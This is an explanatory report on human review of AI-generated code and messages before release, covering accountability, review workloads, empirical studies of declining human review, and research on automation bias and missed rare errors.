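# Human review of AI-generated work before release: obligations, limits and accountability

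## What a person takes on by approving AI-made work

In human review of AI-generated work, a person examines what an AI system has produced before anyone outside the team depends on it. The work may be code, an email to a customer, a report, a court filing, or an action such as issuing a refund. Companies have long asked a second person to check important work, but now the employee who submits it may have written none of it and may not have read all of it.

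Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have said that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic also reports that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the outputs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company where about 90% of proposed code changes carried the company's own "created by AI" label by April 2026. These are all the companies' own counts. They measure different things (new code, research tasks, labelled changes), and none shows how much of the code a person read.

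Organisations disagree about whether people should review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, that require human review of every change. It also quotes the instructions that StrongDM, a security company, gives its AI systems: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

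### From request to release

Suppose an employee of a billing company wants late fees to start after ten days' grace. She is the submitter, the person who directs an AI system and puts its work forward. She describes the change to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. The agent edits several files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the main body of code. Other software, often including a second AI system, then checks the change. This is called automated review when no person reads along. A colleague, the reviewer, reads the changed lines, asks questions and may send the work back. The approver, very often the same colleague, then records consent. At release, the code goes into production, the running systems that customers depend on, and the next invoices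 follow the new rule.

Who may act as approver depends on the settings. GitHub, a site where many companies keep their code, offers an agent called Copilot. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, your own approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the number of approvals the company requires. GitHub's older wording is clearer that the person who asked for the change may approve it, but someone else must approve it too. If the company doesn't require approvals, the rule has no effect and the submitter can hold all three roles.

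Software can also give the approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count toward the required number. A company that turns it on can have a complete approval record for a change that no person examined. Human consent then comes from whoever chose the setting or whoever merges the change.

An email goes through fewer steps before release. A customer complains that a company billed her twice. A support employee asks an AI system for a reply, gets a draft that apologises and promises a refund within five days, changes a line and sends it. He has acted as submitter, reviewer and approver within a minute. At some firms, a team leader reads replies that promise money and is then the approver. If an AI agent sends replies on its own, nobody approves the individual emails, and the closest thing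 to an approver is the manager who gave the agent standing permission to send them.

### What review did when people wrote the work

Review used to serve four purposes: finding errors, spreading knowledge of the work through the team, authorising release, and establishing who would be accountable if something went wrong.

The best-known evidence on the first two comes from a 2012 study at Microsoft. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for review, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors. Another 29% suggested tidier or more readable code. All but one of the interviewees said they also reviewed to learn or teach. Managers wanted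 more than one person to understand each part of the code, and wanted nobody to be able to change it in secret.

The other two jobs link a named person to the work. At Google, any engineer may propose a change and any other may endorse it, but an owner of that part of the code acts as gatekeeper and must also agree that the change belongs there. When the code later fails, people can check the record to see whom to ask.

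All of this assumed that at least the author understood the work. Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that understanding the change was their main difficulty. They read the description, tried running the code and sent emails, and in 20% to 40% of cases they went to talk to the author in person. This let them rely on the author's understanding. The assumption did not always hold. Interviewees complained that authors would describe one change and make several, and long before AI systems wrote code, programmers were pasting in code they did not understand. Still, the author had made the choices and could usually explain them.

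### Which jobs fail when nobody understood it

With AI-made work, there may be no author who can explain it. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large multinational company in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered the question, 24% said that at least half the time they met an author who could not explain or justify a change. 49% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said it happened less often. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. For difficult logic, 70.9% would ask the author to clarify a human-written change, but only 50.0% would do so for an AI-written one. One respondent explained that "there's no author intent to appeal to".

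Both studies rely on people's reports about their own work. Newman and colleagues also found no clear increase in problems that the author should have caught, and their respondents said authors failed to act on comments less often than before. Reviewers therefore seem to have more trouble getting a change explained, though they can still get it fixed.

Some of the four jobs are harmed more than others. Finding errors gets harder where it depended on asking the author, though tests and automated review can do part of it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes much further, arguing that AI reviewers now match trained people at reporting defects, and that human reviewers approve an agent's changes because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes using a second, independent agent, with people stepping in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a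 change crosses a set level of risk.

Review's role in spreading knowledge is more at risk. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that review felt less like an opportunity for mentoring and 19% disagreed. Opinion split 43% to 38%, too close to call, on whether review had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a causal theory from practitioners' writing, proposes that deeper review increases shared ownership and knowledge transfer, and that automated review undermines both. The split survey answer neither confirms nor refutes this hypothesis about the mechanism.

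A person can authorise the release of a change even if nobody understands it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the company kept merging changes. Approval also records who is accountable, but that person may be unable to answer questions about the change. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a main reason to pause review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one.

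Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless" and conclude that the reviewer must be made to understand the output. *The End of Code Review* takes much the same view of such approval but concludes that the person should leave the loop. They therefore disagree mainly about whether a machine that finds the errors does everything review was for. Finding the errors does not settle who is accountable for the work.

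### Accountable, responsible, liable

People use "accountable", "responsible" and "liable" interchangeably, but the differences matter for approvers. You are accountable if others may demand an explanation from you and judge it, responsible if you caused or controlled the outcome, and liable if you have to pay, which the law decides by its own rules.

Suppose the new code charges a late fee to customers who paid on day nine. The approver is accountable, since his name is on the change and his manager wants to know what happened. Responsibility is shared more widely, among the submitter who gave a vague instruction, the approver who could have stopped the change, the manager who pressed for speed and the firm that built the agent. The billing company will probably refund the fees. Bodkin and colleagues propose that whoever directed the work and accepted its results should be accountable for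 all of it, however much the AI did. This rule keeps the submitter from shifting accountability to the approver or the agent.

A person can be answerable for an outcome without deserving blame for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could have acted differently in a way that would have affected the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might come of it. Because the condition includes what she should have known, a doctor who never opened the test results cannot plead ignorance of what was in them.

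A person has accountability without understanding when they must answer for a piece of work and had the power to stop it, but lacked the knowledge to use that power well. Whether it is fair to blame them depends on why they lacked that knowledge. An approver who had a free hour and a readable change but signed without looking can fairly be blamed, because they chose not to find out what they were approving.

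Another approver has a queue of forty changes, a submitter who cannot explain any of them and a manager who counts merges. He is formally free to refuse, and there is some case that he should, since a signature tells others that somebody checked. But his colleagues can make refusing difficult. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one developer told Newman and colleagues; another mentioned the need to merge three pull requests a week. In the survey, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% felt it less often. As refusing gets harder, the approver has less control as well as less knowledge, and some of the blame belongs with whoever set the pace.

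### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes one way that blame can be misplaced. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technical system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that this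 account left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had tolerated faulty filters for weeks.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 was similar. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the automatic protections shut off, and the pilots, suddenly in control, raised the nose of a stalling aircraft. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the flight, no matter how much of it a computer flies.

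The pattern is not universal. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, where the blame reached the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault from the machine, and nearly two years passed between the first overdose and the publicity, which gave inquiries enough time to find the software error.

These are a few accidents chosen to illustrate an idea, and they concern public blame, mainly in America, rather than law. They show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often. Unlike a pilot in a stall, an approver faces no alarm, and the work can usually wait a day. This makes it easier to blame approvers fairly. It also gives anyone judging an approval specific things to find out, such as what the approver could see, how long they had, and what would have happened to them if they had said no.

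### How much there is to understand

An approver can understand AI-made work on at least three levels, and can reach one without reaching the next. The lowest is knowing what the work is for, for example that late fees should now start after ten days. The next is being able to predict what the work does, for instance to an invoice that the customer has half paid or one that falls due on a public holiday. The highest is being able to explain why the work is built the way it is, such as why the code rounds the fee before converting the currency, and what would break if someone reversed the order. The same levels apply to approving an email. A support employee may know that the reply is meant to settle a complaint without foreseeing what the customer will take it to promise, or knowing which clause of the refund policy supports that promise.

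Review seems to be moving toward the lowest level, which is knowing what a change is for. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviewing had shifted toward things like design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem. Both can be good uses of a reviewer's time, but knowing a change's purpose is not enough to catch one that achieves it and breaks something else. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have damaged the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team found out only after adding the code.

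A reviewer has to predict how the code will behave to find errors of that kind. The programmers Bacchelli and Bird surveyed rated finding defects as the purpose of review that needs the most understanding. Rahman and colleagues' respondents appear to require more understanding for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said they had checked enough when they could reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes.

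Answering for the work afterwards requires explaining it, but this requirement needs a limit because few people can explain every part of a large system, whoever wrote it. Bodkin and colleagues ask only that somebody in the responsible group understand each key aspect, and they exempt questions that nobody in the field can yet answer, such as the root causes of an AI model's behaviour. A group can meet that standard even when no single member could. However, the approval record may carry only one name, and readers cannot tell from it whether that person understood the whole change or relied on colleagues who did.

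## What happens to review when AI output outgrows the reviewers

Understanding a change takes a reviewer time at any of these levels, and AI tools add changes without adding hours to anyone's week.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

In a hypothetical team, eight developers review one another's work. They submit 60 changes a week, and each takes 30 minutes to read properly, so the team needs 60 × 30 ÷ 60 = 30 hours of review a week. Each developer can spare four hours a week for it, which gives the team 8 × 4 = 32 hours, just enough to keep up.

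Then AI tools triple the output. The 180 weekly changes need 90 hours of reading. The team finds four more reviewers, which brings it to 48 hours, and it is still 42 hours short every week. It can respond in several ways:

- Keep the 30-minute reading. Reviewers get through 96 changes and the other 84 join a queue. After four weeks 336 changes are waiting, which is three and a half weeks of work even if nobody submits anything new.
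- Give every change a reviewer but less time. Each change gets 16 minutes.
- Ask for more hours. Each reviewer now spends seven and a half hours a week on review.
- Release some changes that no person has read. That means 84 of the 180, or 47%.
- Submit only what reviewers can read. Output then rises by 60%, and most of the promised gain disappears.

Thirty minutes per change may also be too low an estimate. At the company described below, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61 as developers adopted AI. If reading time grew in proportion, 180 changes would need about 157 hours, more than three times what the team has. Automated review could shorten the reading by removing easy errors first, but even if changes stayed at their old size, it would have to cut reading time from 30 minutes to 16 for the team to review them all.

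### A company that told its engineers to double their output

He and colleagues studied a customer-support software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the main codebase per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. It gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

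The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, rather than comparing users with non-users, because the early adopters were already far more prolific than their colleagues. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If those colleagues' output rose by 10%, only an adopter's rise beyond 10% counted. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people adopted at different dates.

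Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5, and the rest of the increase includes company-wide trends. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

The study's review figures are weaker evidence than its output figures because they show one company's trend over time, with no comparison group. The researchers present them as descriptive.

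### What gave way

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Human review fell from 89% to 68% of changes, while automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive review, in which a person leaves at least one written comment, fell from about 39% of changes to about 21%. The share of changes that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

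Of every 100 changes before the surge, 39 got a written comment from a person, 50 were approved without comment and 11 got no human review. The company later handled about 310 changes for every 100 it had handled before. Of those 310, roughly 65 got a comment, 150 were approved without comment and 100 got no human review. People were commenting on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed had risen about ninefold.

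The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which.

Review seems to have thinned because there were so many changes to review, whether or not AI had made them. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-labelled changes were just as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled changes also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

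The company also let the queue grow for a while. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of substantively reviewed changes took more than about 63 hours from the first saved edit to the merge. This figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The figure for all changes recovered much better because a growing share of them skipped substantive review. Some of this was deliberate, as the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the period. The fall in human review therefore reflects both this policy and any lapses by overworked reviewers, and the study cannot separate the two.

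### Merge and revert rates stayed nearly flat

He and his colleagues looked for signs that more bad code got through once human reviewers reviewed less, as it should have if they had been stopping a lot of it, but found none. The share of submitted changes that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

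They also checked whether developers had to go back and repair AI-labelled changes. After merging one, developers opened more bug fixes in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code), but they also opened more new features there, as they would if they were simply more active. The two effects differed by 0.3 percentage points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

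The share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half, but reverts did not jump, and both findings deserve equal weight. This is evidence for the view that tests and automated review can do much of the work of human reviewers. It also fits Bacchelli and Bird's older finding that few review comments concern defects. Many of the missing comments may have been about tidiness or requests for explanation.

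The researchers call the results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they explain why they claim no more than that. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review itself has become more lenient or automatic. Reverts count only the faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo, so they would not include a wrong late fee that no customer disputes, or code that works today but that nobody can safely change next year. Developers may also have used the AI label more on safer changes, and the researchers could not see which files a later fix touched. They had no records of defects or incidents, and no measure of how hard the code had become to maintain.

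The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays steady. If volume triples and the share of reverts stays the same, there are three times as many reverts to handle. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their old level, while all pull requests rose to about 1.8 times. By that measure, each change was a little less likely to be a revert, but the total number of reverts still grew.

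The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this. It had unlimited access to tools and many new repositories, and the gains in output were small and statistically uncertain in the older ones. A firm with mostly old code could gain less output from AI and find the AI's changes harder to review.

### Four counts of unreviewed changes in open source

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their review history, so researchers can count reviews across thousands of projects, but their results differ widely.

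*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) and *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) both start from AIDev, a 2025 collection of pull requests made with coding agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes a separate study that followed 2,860 projects until February 2026. Bodkin and colleagues counted reviews up to June 2026 in 2,135 repositories belonging to AI developers, using early 2024 as a baseline.

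| Study | Changes counted | What "no review" means | AI-made | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agents' changes in popular repositories | No recorded comment from a person or an AI system | 61% | 35% of human-written changes, in a smaller set of repositories |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged changes that people made with an agent | No comment or review except from the author or bots | 79% | 20% of human-only changes |
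| *3100 Opinions* | Merged changes, February 2026 | No review by any person | About 12% | About 14% of human-written changes |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged changes, June 2026, without the highest-volume accounts | No formal review by a person other than the author | 29% | 21% of changes with no detected AI use |

The figures differ partly because they cover different dates, so a high one from 2025 and a low one from 2026 can both be right. In *3100 Opinions*, more than half of merged agent changes had no human review in mid-2025, and the share then fell to about 12%. The typical time to merge an agent change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. Projects may have tried out agents casually at first and then begun to treat their changes like anyone else's.

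Differences in dates cannot explain the whole gap. For February 2026, *3100 Opinions* gives 12%, while Bodkin and colleagues' data give 38%. February was a bad month in their series, but the figures for January and March were still 25% and 28%.

### Who counts as a reviewer

A likely reason for the remaining gap is how the studies treat reviews by the person who asked the agent for the change. *3100 Opinions* counts them as human review, whereas Bodkin and colleagues exclude reviews by whoever opened the pull request. In the average project in *3100 Opinions*, the requester was the only person involved in 40.1% of agent changes, while the author was the only person involved in 21.5% of human-written changes.

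Whether agent changes had an independent person involved more or less often than human-written ones depends on how the requester is counted. If the requester counts as the author, an independent person was involved in about 25% of agent changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author and the requester as an independent reader, the figure for agent changes rises to about 66%. GitHub's rule follows the first view by not counting a requester's own approval of a Copilot change. That view is safer for judging whether a second person looked.

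Gao and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of merged changes had no human comment or review when an agent opened the pull request under its own account, compared with 79% when a person opened it under their own name. Their count excludes whoever opened the request, so an employee who reads an agent's code can be counted as a reviewer in the first case but not in the second. This probably does not explain the whole gap. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes were merged in about four hours on average, and Gao and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that many were easy tasks.

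Duma and colleagues treat a pull request with no comments as unreviewed, because they cannot tell a silent approval from no review at all. By that rule, the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company, about half of all its changes, would not have counted as human review. Under the same rule, a comment from an AI system counts as a review. Only 16% of the agents' changes in Duma and colleagues' full sample had any visible human participation.

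### Which projects, and how to average them

The 61% from Duma and colleagues and the 35% for human-written changes come from different sets of projects, so they are not directly comparable. In the repositories with both kinds of change, 29% of agents' changes had no recorded review, slightly less than the share for human-written ones. People took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. In the rest of the sample, the agents' unreviewed share works out to 74%. The high overall figure therefore depends heavily on which projects use agents, and it is weak evidence that a given team reviews an agent's changes less than a colleague's.

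About 26% of human comments on agents' changes in those shared repositories were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. An organisation that counts comments as proof of scrutiny would count those instructions too.

The choice of averaging method can also reverse a result. Suppose one project merges 900 AI-made changes and reviews 10% of them, while nine small projects merge ten each and review them all. Pooling the changes gives a review rate of 18%, which describes the typical change. Averaging the ten projects' rates gives 91%, which describes the typical project. In Bodkin and colleagues' June 2026 data, people reviewed 71% of AI-made changes and 79% of the others when every change counted equally. When the researchers weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, both figures were 78%.

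The pooled figures also leave out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one of the quarters studied. Reviewers looked at about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. This looks much like the company's experience of volume growing faster than review, but the June figure was 44% in projects active throughout the study. Bodkin and colleagues also chose the accounts by volume without checking whether they used AI.

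In the same study, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024. By June 2026 they left 1.82 on changes with no detected AI use and 1.44 on AI-made ones. Much of the fall comes from changes getting longer, though Bodkin and colleagues take it as a sign of reduced attention. Their totals work out at about 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and about 1.1 for both groups in June 2026. Reviewers were therefore writing about a quarter less per change, on changes that were at least 65% longer. That still suggests thinner review, but the decline is much smaller than the per-line figures imply. Some of the changes with no detected AI use were surely AI-made too, because the researchers could detect only AI use that leaves a trace.

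None of these samples closely resembles a company with a target to meet. The two studies with the latest data count only merged changes, so a project that copes by leaving changes unmerged can keep its review rate high. The company in He and colleagues' study measured its engineers by what they merged. Its review rate also had further to fall, because humans reviewed nearly everything there at the start but very few of the agents' changes in open source.

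### Surveys from companies that sell the remedy

Two surveys, one of managers and one of developers, suggest that unread AI code is common. Both come from companies that sell ways of catching faults in AI code, and both rely on self-reports.

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring production systems, commissioned an online survey of 200 American technology decision-makers at larger companies. All were managers or above, used AI in software engineering and had a say in buying software. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026) reports that 62% said their teams "trust AI code before review". According to IT Brief UK, the 62% said that their teams often trusted AI code enough to send it into production without checking it line by line by hand. These descriptions differ, because a reviewer who reads the tests and the risky parts of a change has reviewed it without checking every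 line.

Even a random sample of 200 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and this sample consisted of potential customers describing their staff's work. In the same survey, 82% reported at least one production failure linked to AI-generated code in six months. Where AI writes most of the code, most failures will be linked to it, whether or not it is worse. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* also repeats New Relic's claim that AI code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in operation as peer-reviewed human code. Since the study is a survey, that figure should be read as managers' estimates. It does not outweigh the flat revert rates reported by He and colleagues, which at least come from a company's records, though neither source shows how many faults reached customers.

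ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reports that 96% of developers surveyed by Sonar, a code review company, did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it. Committing saves a change to the project's history, usually before a colleague sees it, so the second figure covers only developers' own checks and doesn't show whether anyone read the code before release.

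Cawley (2026) reports on a further study in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, with a headline adding that verification "has not kept pace with that shift". But teams that read every line also ship AI-generated code, so shipping it doesn't show that review is missing. To show a shortfall, a survey would have to ask how often teams release AI-generated code that nobody has read or understood, and how often they do the same with human-written code. Without that comparison, the answers could not show that AI made the problem worse, because few people fully understand every change they merge, whoever wrote it.

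## Why reviewers pass errors, and what makes them look harder

A review record shows that somebody approved the work but doesn't establish whether they would have noticed an error. Experiments suggest that reviewers may miss errors because they defer to a machine's answer, stop searching early when errors are rare, approve by habit after many requests, or lose the skills they need for checking. Much of this research comes from medicine, baggage screening and recruitment, where researchers can know in advance which answers are wrong.

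### Deferring to a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give less weight to evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) describes two kinds of error it produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a support employee sends a refund promise that the policy on his screen rules out. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a reviewer skips a file because the automated review left no comments on it.

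In the clearest experiment on errors of commission, which Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The tool was simulated, and the researchers controlled its suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

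Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested grade was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

An employer can't use these figures to estimate how often its own reviewers will defer. Three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with tools in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare right advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap is due to right advice improving decisions. Another simulated study, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, compared both kinds of advice with a baseline in 223 health professionals. It found that correct AI advice made accurate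 decisions much more likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

On errors of omission, Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with errors. Still, the readers were in a similar position to someone who reads a code change after an automated reviewer has found nothing wrong.

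In a later randomised trial, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a large language model's advice when they wished. Those given advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so the training didn't remove the problem. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group.

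People may defer to other people much as they defer to AI. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether the advice was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A reviewer who approves a respected colleague's change with little scrutiny may be making the same mistake.

### Why some output is harder to check

AI advice can also make people much better at detecting problems. In a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. But when 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%.

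Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains the contrast. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trials did not test this explanation, but it fits the claim in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more when output is harder to verify. An approver can check in seconds whether an email states the right refund amount, but checking whether a long report draws the right conclusion may mean redoing the analysis.

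Reviewers who distrust AI can still pass its errors if they don't check its work. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behavior, distinct from trust in the system, and note that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. This is how developers in Sonar's survey could distrust AI code and still not check it.

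### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers also adjust to how often they find anything. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people become much less accurate when the thing they are looking for seldom appears. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in one artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

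Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in that session. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers estimated that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in screening, and added that people can't overcome the effect just by telling themselves the task is important.

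How often each type of target appears also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches from a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of those rare items, but 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the same holds for AI-made work, a reviewer could stay good at spotting an agent's usual mistakes while missing one that comes up once a year.

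Eye-tracking studies help explain why reviewers pass errors. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests they want more evidence before reporting a target. In code review, that would mean skimming the later files and letting a doubtful line pass.

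Not every experiment supports the view that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people often notice the target but respond too quickly, and that they catch the mistake if they can correct their last answer. If so, a short delay between approval and release, during which reviewers could withdraw approval, might let them catch some errors, though not those in lines they never looked at. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when lesions were rare, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

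The experiments give good reason to expect a similar effect in review, but not to expect one of the same size, because none of the participants were reading code or emails. A baggage screener knows roughly what a knife looks like, while a reviewer may not know what form the error will take. But the reviewer can run tests and ask questions.

### When a better AI system gets less scrutiny

If people look less carefully when errors are rare, improving the AI system could make its reviewer worse. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications solely on the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that included maths scores, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters worked either without AI or with a system they knew to be right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the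 time.

Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, and were less accurate on a ten-point scale that combined their decisions with their confidence. They also got fewer decisions right, but that difference was not statistically significant. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Recruiters did better with any of the AI systems than without AI, and did best with the perfect system.

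This can happen even when people act sensibly. In a simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking properly guarantees the right answer but takes effort equal to *C*. Checking is therefore worth 1 − *C* and following the AI is worth the probability that it is right, so the recruiter checks only when that probability is below 1 − *C*.

Suppose *C* is 0.1. If the recruiter thinks a recommendation is 80% likely to be right, she checks it and always decides correctly. If she thinks it is 95% likely to be right, she accepts it and is wrong 5% of the time. She is better off with the second system, averaging 0.95 instead of 0.9, but her employer gets more mistakes. Real checking is imperfect, but Dell'Acqua notes that the same tension would remain.

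### How many errors escape

Escaped errors are those that pass every check and come to light only after release. Their number can fall even as a reviewer gets worse at catching errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 items, of which 10% contain an error. She catches 80 of the 100 errors, and 20 escape. The AI system then improves until only 1% of items contain an error. Because she now rarely finds one, her catch rate halves to 40%, and six of the ten errors in 1,000 items escape.

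She has become a much worse reviewer, but customers receive fewer errors. Even if she stopped reading altogether, only ten would escape.

The catch rates here are assumptions. The number of escaped errors is the number of items, times the error rate, times the miss rate. In the example the error rate fell to a tenth while the miss rate tripled from 20% to 60%, so the total fell. Changing the assumptions can reverse or nearly cancel the gain:

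| What changes | Escaped errors before | Escaped errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the example above | 100 errors, 20% missed: 20 | 10 errors, 60% missed: 6 |
| The reviewer was excellent to begin with | 100 errors, 5% missed: 5 | 10 errors, 60% missed: 6 |
| The AI system improves only to a 5% error rate | 100 errors, 20% missed: 20 | 50 errors, 60% missed: 30 |
| The number of items also triples | 100 errors, 20% missed: 20 | 30 errors, 60% missed: 18 |

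A modest improvement in an AI system is riskier than a large one if reviewers relax just as much in response. Dell'Acqua's better system made 15 mistakes per 100 applications and the weaker one made 25. If recruiters missed the AI's mistakes 1.7 times as often with the better system, about as many would get through as with the weaker one.

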